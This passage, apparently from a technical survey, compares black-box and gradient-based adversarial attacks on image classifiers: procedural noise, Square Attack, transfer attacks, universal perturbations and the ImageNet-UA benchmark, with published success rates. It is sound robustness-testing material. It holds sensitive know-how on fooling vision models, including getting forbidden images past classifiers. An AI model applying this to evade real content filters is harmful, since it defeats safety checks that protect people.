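| Changes to the boundary attack | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 33% |
| Gradients from a surrogate model | 6% | 38% |
| Larger changes where the two images differ most | 4% | 44% |
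| Perlin noise | 8% | 57% |
| All three | 10% | 85% |

Perlin noise helped more than either of the other changes alone. These success rates are not comparable with the noise search's 91.6%, because forcing a particular label without access to probabilities is much harder. The ℓ2 limit also allows individual pixels to change by more than 0.05 if others change by less.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested a similar idea without procedural noise. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and allowed random changes only to the waves with the lowest frequencies. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction reduces the number of variables from 150,528 to 2,352. This setting was about the best for random noise on ResNet-50.

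They also measured how small the search space can be before attacks begin to fail. A white-box attack restricted to 2,352 variables still succeeded on every image, though its average squared change was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. With 588 variables it succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on only 56.0%. The four-parameter noise search can do better because its patterns change the image much more. A pattern that changes every value by 16 grey levels has a mean squared change of about 0.0039 on the 0–1 scale, about 25 times the average in the test with 147 variables.

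Sampling only low frequencies reduced the median number of queries for the boundary attack from 4,020 to 1,128. But Guo and colleagues also fixed one of the step sizes, which halved the number of queries per step, so the low-frequency noise accounts for only part of the reduction. The comparison is cleaner for an attack that estimates gradients from random samples, because they changed only the sampling. Its median for targeted attacks fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

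The bandit attack benefits from the same property of images. In tests by Co and colleagues, its assumption about neighbouring pixels raised the success rate at 1,000 queries from 47.6% to 73.6%. Broad patterns, whether Perlin noise, cosine waves or tiles of equal colour, are evidently better guesses than independent pixel changes.

### Square Attack and its successors

The bandit attack was the standard only briefly. Square Attack, published in 2019, also uses the model's output scores but does not estimate a gradient. It begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel in each stripe to +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and shrink during the search.

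The table gives the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Network | ε on 0–255 | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 12.75 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.75 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 12.75 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| Inception v3 | 4 | 94.6% | 1,013 | 391 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.7% | 652 | 213 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 99.5% | 424 | 115 |

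A median of 1 query means the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. These stripes are close to procedural noise, since a program can compute them from a seed without using the image or the model. On ResNet-50, starting from stripes instead of independent pixel noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

Square Attack removes most of the advantage that Co and colleagues found for the noise search over the bandit attack. It succeeds on nearly every image, including those that no Perlin pattern affects, with a smaller limit on pixel changes (12.75 grey levels instead of 16). The noise search may still do better at very low query counts. Its successful attacks averaged 7.0 queries, so at least three quarters of them took 24 or fewer. This means it succeeded on at least 69% of the images within 24 queries, compared with about half for Square Attack. The noise search's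 larger limit could explain some or all of this difference. Neither this study nor the later ones below compared the two attacks under equal conditions.

Square Attack was still the usual point of comparison in 2026. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the content of the image, and *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but searches with several candidate solutions at once. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, the best attacks that use the model's scores need dozens of queries, while those that use only labels need thousands.

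Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, include a vision transformer in their tests. Their attack, RIBA, trains a small network on past query results to predict which perturbations will work, then uses those predictions to refine its next guess. It searches over 32 × 32 patterns and enlarges them to fit the image. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 12.75 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

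| Attack and network | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, Inception v3 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| RIBA, Inception v3 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Square Attack, ViT-B/16 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA, ViT-B/16 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack's median query count more than triples on the transformer, while RIBA's rises by only a fifth. Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's larger increase to its striped starting pattern, which suits convolutional networks. Much of the Perlin search's speed also comes from patterns that work on the first attempt, so it could slow down on transformers too, but Krone and colleagues did not test procedural noise.

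Other recent attacks set limits on something besides the change to each pixel. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 1% or 2% of the image and needs up to a few thousand queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image generator and evaluates the results with several image-quality scores. Their query counts are weak evidence of how efficient a noise search is under an ℓ∞ limit.

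To test whether procedural noise still has an advantage, one could run the Perlin search and Square Attack on the same images with the same ε, and plot the share of images fooled after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. In practice, the two also work well in sequence. The Perlin search uses about 15 queries per image with a limit of 100, and Square Attack can then be run on the roughly 8% of images not yet fooled.

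## How procedural noise compares with gradient-based pixel attacks

A tester who has the weights of the model, or of a similar one, can follow the gradient instead of searching by trial and error. The table compares procedural noise with gradient attacks on single images and with universal perturbations computed from gradients. Success rates are at ε = 16 for noise and single-image attacks, and at ε = 10 for universal perturbations.

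| | Procedural noise | Gradient attack on each image | Universal perturbation from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | None for a random pattern; outputs for a search | Weights of the target or a surrogate | Weights of the target or a surrogate; for some methods, training images |
| Computing cost | One short calculation | 10 gradients per image, or hundreds with newer methods | Up to thousands of gradient steps, but only once |
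| Free dimensions | About 4, plus a seed | 150,528 or 268,203 for every image | 150,528 or 268,203 in total |
| Success on a known model | 84% to 98%, with the best of 1,000 Perlin patterns for each image | About 100% | 64% to 98% with recent methods |
| Transfer to an unknown model | About 46% on Inception v3 for a typical Perlin pattern | 18% to 99% on Inception v3, depending on the method | 42% to 51% on Inception v3, 74% to 93% on VGG-19 |
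| Universality | High | Low | High |
| Forcing a chosen label | Only a few labels, on some images | Nearly always on a known model, less often on an unknown one | Possible with some methods |
| Visibility at equal ε | Broad bands, easy to notice | Mostly fine speckle | Textures similar to procedural noise |

These rates come from different experiments, so they allow only a rough comparison. Comparing the attacks at equal ε also somewhat favours procedural noise, because it is more visible than gradient-based perturbations at the same ε.

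Generating procedural noise requires no gradients and takes several orders of magnitude less computation than a gradient-based pixel attack. A ten-step PGD attack computes ten gradients per image. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) proposes a stronger attack, AFA, that draws 20 samples at each of ten steps and computes four gradients per sample, for a total of 800 gradients per image, or 4 million for a test set of 5,000 images.

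### What a small family of patterns leaves out

Four parameters can describe only a tiny part of what the budget allows. Let S be the set of patterns that the noise function can produce and B the set of all perturbations within the budget. Every member of S is also in B, so for any image x and loss L

max L(x + s) over s ∈ S ≤ max L(x + δ) over δ ∈ B

Procedural noise is one kind of perturbation, so the share of images on which it fools the model is a lower bound on the share on which some perturbation of the same size would.

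The linear model used earlier to explain FGSM shows roughly how low this bound could be. If all the weights are equally large, the damage from a pattern of +ε and −ε depends on how many of its signs match those of the gradient. FGSM matches all 268,203 of them for an Inception v3 image. A random pattern matches about 50%, and the best of 10,000 random patterns matches about 50.4%, so even that one shifts the score less than 1% as far as FGSM does. A search through 10,000 Perlin patterns would do no better if the patterns were unrelated to what the network had learned. It succeeds because networks respond unusually strongly to Perlin patterns.

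Perlin noise still fails on some images, even after many attempts. When Co and colleagues tried 1,000 Perlin patterns on each image at ε = 16, the share of correctly classified images that withstood all of them ranged from about 2% on VGG-19 to 16% on Inception-ResNet v2. A longer search on Inception v3 barely increased the attack's success rate.

Other perturbations can still fool a network on the images that procedural noise leaves correctly classified. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, seven gradient attacks that used Inception v3's weights fooled that network on 99.9% or 100% of 1,000 images, also at ε = 16. The paper's AFA attack, computed on Inception v3 and applied to Inception-ResNet v2, fooled the second network on 95.4% of the images. So a tester with a good surrogate but no access to Inception-ResNet v2 could do better than one who tried 1,000 Perlin patterns on each image.

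The gap probably widens as the budget shrinks. *ProTransformer* (2024) tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10 using PGD with full access to the weights. A standard ViT's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 34.6% when no pixel value changed by more than 1/255, and to 1.8% at 4/255. There are no procedural noise results for the same models, but Yan and colleagues found signs of a similar trend on CIFAR-10. Their noises outperformed learned universal perturbations on VGG-19 only at budgets of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale) and above, not at 0.0155 (about 4). Noise that isn't fitted to the model apparently needs more contrast to have an effect.

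Adding noise parameters would allow stronger attacks but make them slower to find. Attacks on individual pixels are the extreme case of this tradeoff, since they can produce any perturbation within the budget but need gradients or many queries to find a good one.

### The transfer test of Yan and colleagues

Success on a known model is weak evidence of how well an attack works when the attacker can't see the weights. To test that case, Yan and colleagues compared their noises with perturbations computed on a surrogate model, Inception v3. They ran three gradient attacks on it, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images and ε = 0.0465 (about 12 on the 0–255 scale), and applied the resulting perturbations to VGG-19.

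The three attacks are close relatives. BIM, also called I-FGSM, is PGD without the random starting point. MIM, or MI-FGSM, adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that keeps the search moving in a steady direction:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and dividing by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) gives each new gradient the same weight.

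The published figures include VGG-19's error on unperturbed images, which Co and colleagues measured as 29.4%. The last column removes this error, assuming that the images behind it stay misclassified when perturbed.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 wrong, all images | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from Inception v3 | 29.2% | about 0% |
| BIM from Inception v3 | 39.4% | 14% |
| MIM from Inception v3 | 40.0% | 15% |
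| Simplex noise, 4D | 61.2% | 45% |
| Worley noise, 100 points | 62.1% | 46% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural noise transfers between networks with little loss of effectiveness and that gradient attacks do not. Noise did transfer much better in this test, but the gradient attacks used for comparison were weak.

PGD had essentially no effect on VGG-19, which is suspicious. A perturbation of that size should raise the error rate at least slightly, since plain random signs at ε = 12 changed 21% of VGG-19's predictions in the 2019 Gabor study. The attacks also succeeded only about 90% of the time on Inception v3, while iterative attacks with access to the model's weights, as these had, normally get close to 100%. A mistake in scaling could explain both results. Keras, which the attack experiments used, feeds Inception v3 pixel values from −1 to 1, and on that scale an ε of 0.0465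 is only about 6 grey levels. Shrinking the images from 299 × 299 to VGG-19's 224 × 224 would also blur fine speckle more than broad noise. These explanations are guesses, because the paper does not give the step size, the number of steps or the resizing method for this test.

Inception v3 was a poor choice of surrogate too. All seven attacks in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* fooled a version of VGG-19 more often when computed on ResNet-50 than on Inception v3, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The comparison also left out attacks, available by 2021, that were designed to transfer better than MIM.

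The noise figures match to four decimal places those from the main experiment on all 50,000 validation images, so the noises and the gradient attacks were probably tested on different sets of images, though this matters little with samples this large. Yan and colleagues got the same ranking on CIFAR-10, where they computed the attacks on ResNet-56 and again tested VGG-19, but they used the same three attacks.

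### Noise beside current transfer attacks

BIM transfers badly because it fits its perturbation too closely to the surrogate. It climbs to a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss, and another network's loss may have no peak in the same place. Most newer attacks are designed to find perturbations that still work when the input changes slightly. DIM, from 2019, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Others average the gradient over many nearby points, which steers the search toward broad, flat peaks. OPS, one of the newest, combines various transformations with random perturbations.

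Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. They computed most of the perturbations on ResNet-50, at ε = 16/255, for 1,000 images. Inception v3 was one of the targets, so these results can be compared with those for the Perlin patterns of Co and colleagues at the same budget and on the same type of network.

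| Perturbation, ε = 16 | Information used | Inception v3 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, median | None | 6% |
| Perlin noise, median | None | 46% |
| Perlin noise, best of 1,000 | Inception v3's outputs on 5,000 images | 66% |
| BIM | ResNet-50's weights | 17.7% |
| MIM | ResNet-50's weights | 37.4% |
| DIM | ResNet-50's weights | 57.1% |
| MEF | ResNet-50's weights | 91.4% |
| OPS | ResNet-50's weights | 98.7% |

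The rates for random signs and Perlin noise exclude images that Inception v3 already misclassified, while the rates for the gradient attacks may include some. This makes little difference to the ranking. Inception v3 misclassified only 17.7% of the images after the BIM attack, so its error rate without any attack was almost certainly no higher. If that rate was 17.7%, DIM fooled 48% of the correctly classified images and OPS fooled 98%. The two experiments used different images, and Wang and colleagues reduced theirs to 224 × 224 pixels, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful.

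A typical Perlin pattern did better than BIM and MIM, about as well as DIM and far worse than the best current attacks. This supports the direction of Yan and colleagues' result for the attacks they chose, but not a general claim that noise transfers better than gradient attacks. Results on VGG-19 are consistent with this. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, seven newer attacks computed on Inception v3 fooled a version of VGG-19 on 67.6% to 91.5% of images at ε = 16/255. Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 61% and 62% for simplex and Worley noise, because the budget was a third larger. With the same budget of 16, the exceptional Perlin pattern that Co and colleagues used to illustrate transfer fooled VGG-19 on about 81% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

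Transfer to vision transformers is harder. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ViT misclassified 7.5% of images under BIM and 14.5% under MIM, but 90.6% under OPS. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the seven attacks in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* fooled ViT-B/16 on 20% to 57% of images. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for procedural noise, so it is unclear whether noise or a mid-range transfer attack works better on transformers.

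Weak baselines are a common problem in this field. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient methods did not beat VMI-FGSM, an older attack, and that some papers on image transformations had compared their methods only with attacks that don't transform images. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the usual test, which sets a budget of 16/255 and counts any wrong label as a success, can also overestimate how well an attack transfers, because a convenient choice of surrogate can produce a high rate too.

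### Universal perturbations computed without images

It is fairer to compare procedural noise with another fixed pattern that works on most images. The original method for making such a pattern, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needs the network's weights and thousands of training images. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) removed the need for images. It feeds the perturbation alone into the network and adjusts it to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible, on the theory that these false responses will overwhelm the responses to a real photograph.

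*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) developed this into GD-UAP, which minimises

−Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + δ)‖₂

where Aᵢ is the output of layer i, δ the perturbation and z a stand-in for a photograph. In the version with no data, z is zero. In the "range prior" version, z is random noise with the average brightness and range of real photographs, and the version with data uses actual photographs. Most values of δ soon reach the limit and stop changing, so the program halves the whole perturbation whenever that happens and continues.

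Yan and colleagues compared these methods with their own noises on VGG-19 at ε = 0.04, or 10.2 on the 0–255 scale. The rates include the roughly 29% of unaltered images that VGG-19 already misclassifies.

| Perturbation | Computed on | Images used | VGG-19 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | GoogLeNet | Yes | 39.9% |
| Fast Feature Fool | VGG-19 | No | 51.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool | VGG-16, VGG-F or GoogLeNet | No | 49.7% to 51.3% |
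| GD-UAP, no data | VGG-19 | No | 52.3% |
| GD-UAP, no data | VGG-16, VGG-F, GoogLeNet or ResNet-152 | No | 40.9% to 54.3% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | GoogLeNet or ResNet-152 | No | 51.3% or 43.9% |
| GD-UAP, with data | GoogLeNet or ResNet-152 | Yes | 52.3% or 49.6% |
| Simplex noise, 4D | – | No | 55.2% |
| Worley noise, 100 points | – | No | 56.0% |

Worley noise beats the best learned perturbation (54.3%) by less than two points, which is a small margin when each noise has only one setting. Two pairs of GD-UAP results for perturbations from different networks are also identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake. The VGG-19 result without data matches the GoogLeNet result with data, and the VGG-16 result without data matches the GoogLeNet result with the range prior.

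Only two of the fourteen learned perturbations were computed on VGG-19, the tested network, and both were versions that use no information about photographs. The comparison omits the strongest versions. Mopuri and colleagues report fooling rates at ε = 10 for perturbations both computed and tested on VGG-19. GD-UAP reached 40.7% without data, 64.7% with the range prior and 75.5% with photographs. Fast Feature Fool reached 43.6% and the original method 80.8%, compared with 8.4% for random noise.

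Yan and colleagues counted wrong predictions instead of changed ones, but their results still bound the fooling rate. If noise left VGG-19 wrong on 55.2% or 56.0% of images and corrected none of its ordinary errors, it must have changed between about 26% and 56% of the predictions. Even the upper end is below the 64.7% that GD-UAP achieved on VGG-19 with the range prior, so a universal perturbation fitted to the tested network is clearly stronger than these noises. It is unclear how the noises compare with perturbations fitted to other networks, because those with the range prior changed between 26.5% and 56.0% of VGG-19's predictions in tests by Mopuri and colleagues, which is almost the same interval.

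### PSP-UAP against Gabor noise

Newer methods transfer much better. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that networks see many different things in a universal perturbation. One network classified a whole perturbation as "safe" but labelled parts of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Lee and colleagues therefore use the unfinished perturbation as a substitute for photographs. Each round of their method, PSP-UAP, has four steps:

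1. Add random noise to the current perturbation, cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size.
2. Rotate, rescale or shuffle parts of each region.
3. Measure how much the perturbation changes the surrogate's output for each region, and give more weight to those where it changes little.
4. Adjust the perturbation to strengthen the responses of the surrogate's convolutional layers, and clip it to the budget.

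The program repeats this up to 10,000 times. Lee and colleagues ran it on a single GPU. The tester doesn't need photographs or access to the target.

Their results can be compared with those of the 2019 Gabor study because both report the share of changed predictions for three of the same network types. The budgets differ slightly, which favours the Gabor noise.

| Target | Gabor, median of 1,000 patterns, ε = 12 | PSP-UAP from other networks, ε = 10 | PSP-UAP from the target, ε = 10 |
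|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 74.1% to 92.6% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 53.0% to 57.6% | 77.6% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 42.3% to 50.7% | 65.4% |

PSP-UAP did better on all three with a smaller budget, even when it had no access to the target. Its weakest result on VGG-19, from the much older network AlexNet, still exceeds the best Gabor pattern's 71.4%. On ResNet-50 the advantage is 6 to 11 points, which is modest for thousands of gradient steps. Perlin noise might close part of this gap, since it did better than Gabor noise at ε = 16, but there are no comparable fooling rates for it at these budgets.

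Other methods have improved as well. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) computed perturbations on AlexNet, using training images, and applied them to VGG-19. Its own method changed 63.0% of predictions, compared with 37.2% for the original method. With only 500 training images, the rates were 58.4% and 22.6%. The budget was probably 10 here too, because the paper's rate for an existing method, SGA, is 59.8%, close to the 61.0% that Lee and colleagues report at that budget.

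Published fooling rates for the same method can vary widely. Lee and colleagues list a rate of 87.3% for GD-UAP on VGG-19, while its inventors reported between 40.7% and 75.5%, depending on the data used. To rank noise against a learned perturbation, a tester should compute both and apply them to the same copy of the network, instead of taking one of the figures from the literature.

### Forcing a chosen label

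Procedural noise is least effective when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. It biases classifiers towards only a few labels, such as "window screen", and produces even those on a minority of images.

A gradient attack can target any label by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. This works almost perfectly on a known network but is difficult to transfer to others. In tests by Wang and colleagues with ε = 16/255 and 300 steps, the SU attack, computed on ResNet-50, produced the chosen label on every image for that network but on only 6.2% for VGG-16. The most successful attack, L2T, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on a ViT. OPS, the strongest attack when any wrong label counts, reached only 19.7% on VGG-16, so untargeted success is a poor predictor of targeted success.

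Some universal perturbations can also make a classifier output a label the attacker chooses. The survey by Weng and colleagues lists F-UAP, Jigsaw-UAP and several methods that train a generator network as able to do this, but classifies Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP and the original universal perturbation method as untargeted only. If the main danger is a specific error, such as a forbidden image passing as a harmless one, testing with procedural noise covers very little of that risk.

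### Which test to run

A network's robustness to one kind of attack does not predict its robustness to the other. The clearest example is a version of Inception-ResNet v2 trained on adversarial images from gradient attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* attacked it with perturbations computed on Inception v3, using a budget of ε = 16/255. Two of the seven attacks fooled it on less than 10% of images, so testing with only those two would have made it look fairly secure. Yet Co and colleagues found that it misclassified 45.9% of images when they added a single Perlin pattern with the same budget. Its error on clean images was 20.1%, so the pattern fooled it on about 32% of the images it had classified correctly. The training had prepared the network for fine speckle, which is not much like the stripes of a Perlin pattern. The strongest of the seven gradient attacks, AFA, fooled it on 50.9% of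 images, so gradient attacks could also expose the weakness if they were strong enough.

The reverse error, mistaking resistance to noise for resistance to other attacks, is easier to make because procedural noise can produce only a small fraction of the possible perturbations. About 8% of the images that Inception v3 classified correctly withstood all 1,000 Perlin patterns, but a gradient attack with access to the weights would fool the network on nearly all of them. A low error rate under noise shows only that a model tolerates those patterns at that perturbation budget, and other attacks could still cause more errors.

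A tester who has the model's weights should estimate the worst case with PGD or a stronger gradient attack, using several random starts and more than one value of ε, especially if the model is supposed to resist adversarial perturbations. Procedural noise is still a useful addition because it takes minutes and doesn't depend on the gradients. If it fools the model more often than the gradient attack does at the same ε, the gradient attack has a fault or has got stuck, because the noise patterns were among the perturbations it could have found.

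The right test for an attacker who can't see the weights but can download similar models is a recent transfer attack computed on several surrogates. Wang and colleagues recommend a varied set of convolutional networks, transformers and defended models as targets. The results on VGG-19 show that BIM and plain PGD are too weak for this test.

Procedural noise is the better choice when the tester has no access to gradients and no suitable surrogate model, for instance when testing a commercial service that returns only labels. It also suits repeated checks, because a developer can run the same few hundred stored patterns on every new version of a model and compare the error rates directly, whereas a gradient attack produces different perturbations for each version. For similar reasons, Co and colleagues suggest procedural noise as a standard test for machine-learning services.

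A physical attacker may be limited to one pattern for all images, for example when the attack is a film over the camera lens. A test of this attack should include random noise patterns and a learned universal perturbation, such as PSP-UAP, computed on a surrogate network. The noise shows what someone could achieve with a few lines of code, and the learned perturbation shows how much more they could achieve with a GPU and a downloaded network.

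## Optimising a noise pattern with gradients

A tester who has the model's weights can also combine procedural noise with a gradient attack. The tester uses the model's gradient to choose numbers that the noise generator would otherwise draw at random. The generator still produces the pattern, so the pattern still consists of stripes, blobs or fog. The tester typically has to choose hundreds or thousands of numbers per image, compared with four for a noise search and 150,528 for a pixel attack.

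### Which parts of a generator have a gradient

Let u be the generator's inputs and G(u) the pattern it produces. The chain rule gives the effect of one input uⱼ on the model's loss L:

∂L/∂uⱼ = Σₚ (∂L/∂xₚ) · (∂Gₚ/∂uⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pixel values p. The backward pass of an ordinary gradient attack supplies the first factor, and the noise formula has to supply the second.

Perlin noise is easy to optimise with gradients because each noise value is a weighted sum of the components of the random vectors at the four surrounding grid points. In the earlier example, the corner (0, 0) has a weight of 0.448 and a horizontal offset of 0.5, so increasing the horizontal component of its vector by 0.1 raises the pixel's noise value by about 0.022. A 224 × 224 image with cells 32 pixels wide has 64 such vectors, or 128 numbers to adjust.

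Gabor noise is just as simple to differentiate if every kernel has its own weight, because the derivative of the noise at a pixel with respect to a weight is that kernel's value at the pixel. Co and colleagues pointed out that separate parameters for each point would give Gabor noise many dimensions, and a gradient attack can use them.

| Part of the generator | Usable gradient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
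| Perlin grid vectors, Gabor weights | Yes | The pattern is a weighted sum of them |
| Gabor period, width and orientation | Yes | The kernel changes smoothly with each |
| Perlin cell width and sine frequency | Yes, but unreliable | A small change can turn a light band dark, so the search gets stuck easily |
| Positions of Worley points | Mostly | Each pixel depends only on its nearest point, which changes abruptly at cell borders |
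| Seed and shuffled list | No | There is nothing between one shuffle and the next |
| Number of octaves or points | No | Only whole numbers are possible |

The conversion to pixel changes can also block the gradient. Taking the sign of the pattern makes the derivative zero almost everywhere, and clipping makes it zero wherever the pattern exceeds the limit. With the strong clipping used in the 2018 draft, only about 4% of pixels would pass any gradient back to the generator. Scaling the pattern during the search avoids this problem.

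Computer graphics has the same problem with discrete settings. In *Node Graph Optimization Using Differentiable Proxies*, Hu, Guerrero and colleagues (2022) adjusted programs that draw materials such as brick and leather until the result matched a photograph. They call most pattern generators non-differentiable, referring to the settings an artist would change rather than the random numbers inside. They trained a neural network to imitate the generator and followed the gradient through the network instead. They first tried 500 random settings to avoid starting near a poor local optimum, and returned to the original generator at the end. The method was not designed to attack classifiers, and a tester who borrowed it would have to check the final pattern with the real generator, because the network only approximates it.

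### The ImageNet-UA attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, optimised several kinds of procedural noise this way. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, tests classifiers on attacks that the developers did not use in training. A 2023 revision has 19 attacks, three of them based on noise generators:

- The Gabor attack adjusts the values at the random points where the program places its kernels.
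- The FBM attack adjusts the grid vectors in several octaves of Perlin noise. FBM stands for fractional Brownian motion, the usual name for a sum of octaves.
- The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, which fills in a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring points and adding a random offset that gets smaller at each finer scale. The attack adjusts the algorithm's parameters.

All three run PGD on the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. An untargeted attack needs to maximise the loss for the correct label, but the printed formula minimises it, which would help the model.

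| Attack | Steps | Step size | Low, medium and high limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 |
| FBM | 30 | 0.006 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.3 |
| Fog | 80 | 0.05 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Pixel PGD, for comparison | 50 | 0.004 | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |

The limits for the noise attacks apply to the generator's inputs, so a Gabor limit of 0.04 does not cap pixel changes at 0.04. These limits are not comparable with the ε values in earlier sections, or with one another. At high strength, the FBM search also cannot reach every value its limit allows, because 30 steps of 0.006 move an input by at most 0.18, while the allowed range is −0.3 to 0.3.

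### Networks trained to resist pixel attacks

The benchmark mainly tests whether training on pixel attacks also protects a network against other changes. The usual method, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. The table gives accuracies at medium strength, and its last column averages them over eight attacks, including Gabor but not fog or FBM.

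| Network and training | Unaltered images | Pixel PGD, 4/255 | Optimised Gabor | Eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
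| Swin-base, ordinary | 85.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 29.9% | 27.7% |

Training ResNet-50 on ℓ∞ attacks raised its accuracy under pixel PGD from 0% to 38.9%, but its accuracy under optimised Gabor noise rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Swin-base, a transformer without adversarial training, got every image wrong under pixel PGD but had the table's highest accuracy under Gabor noise.

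The 29.9% accuracy reported for DINOv2, a transformer trained mostly on unlabelled images, under the Gabor attack may be too high. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of pixel attacks, DINOv2's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 15.3% to 0.0%. The Gabor attack also uses plain PGD, so a better optimiser might lower the 29.9%.

An earlier version of the benchmark, which used ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet classes, included fog among its main attacks. Each attack ran for 200 steps toward a random wrong label. Training on ℓ∞ attacks with ε up to 4 (on the 0–255 scale) improved both resistance to pixel attacks and the average score over all kinds of attack. With ε of 8 or more, resistance to pixel attacks continued to rise but the average fell. Training on ℓ2 attacks substantially improved resistance to Gabor noise and every other attack except fog.

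### What the gradient adds to a random draw

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks without optimisation, drawing the generator's inputs at random. They then used 1,000 images to test whether patterns optimised on one network worked on others. The table shows accuracy under Gabor noise.

| Network | Unaltered images | Random pattern | Optimised on another network | Optimised on this network |
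|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 47.7% | 37.7% to 40.2% | 30.4% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 66.1% | 58.3% to 62.7% | 23.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 72.8% | 66.5% to 67.0% | 34.2% |
| Swin-small, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 71.1% | 57.7% | 54.5% to 56.5% | 47.8% |

Optimising the pattern on the tested network lowered accuracy by 10 to 43 percentage points more than a random pattern did, while optimising it on a surrogate network lowered accuracy by only 1 to 10 points more. For ResNet-50, the random pattern, which needs no gradients, accounted for more than half of the total drop in accuracy.

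However, the results for ResNet-50 are inconsistent. Optimised Gabor noise left it with 30.4% accuracy in this experiment but 0.9% in the main one, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the main result is right, using the gradient lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points instead of 17.

The table also has some of the missing evidence on newer architectures. Random Gabor noise lowered the accuracy of ViT-small by about 12 points and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny by about 9, but ResNet-50 by more than 27. ConvNeXt-V2 is a convolutional network, so the difference is not simply between convolutional networks and transformers. It is still unclear how these networks would fare against Co and colleagues' noise at ε = 16, because the two noise strengths are on different scales.

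The ranking of networks by accuracy under attack can also depend on whether the noise is random or optimised. Averaged over the eight attacks, random versions left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 55.2% accuracy and the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks with 40.6%, largely because the second network was less accurate to begin with. Optimised versions reversed the order, leaving them with 1.6% and 10.0% respectively. Random noise is the more suitable test when the concern is accidental patterns, and optimised noise when it is an attacker who has the network's weights.

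Kaufmann and colleagues also compared their method with a random search. With 1,000 tries per image, the search left accuracy at 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for the gradient method. This probably exaggerates the benefit of gradients. A single random draw reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to about 55%, and further draws can only lower that. The random search must therefore have used a more robust network or weaker settings, but Kaufmann and colleagues do not name the network used in this comparison.

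### Fog optimised for aerial photographs

The 2026 study by Zhuang and colleagues applies gradients to Perlin fog. Their attack, FogFool, starts with the six octaves of Perlin noise described earlier as a fog mask C, with values from 0 to 1. It whitens the mask slightly and blends it with the photograph x:

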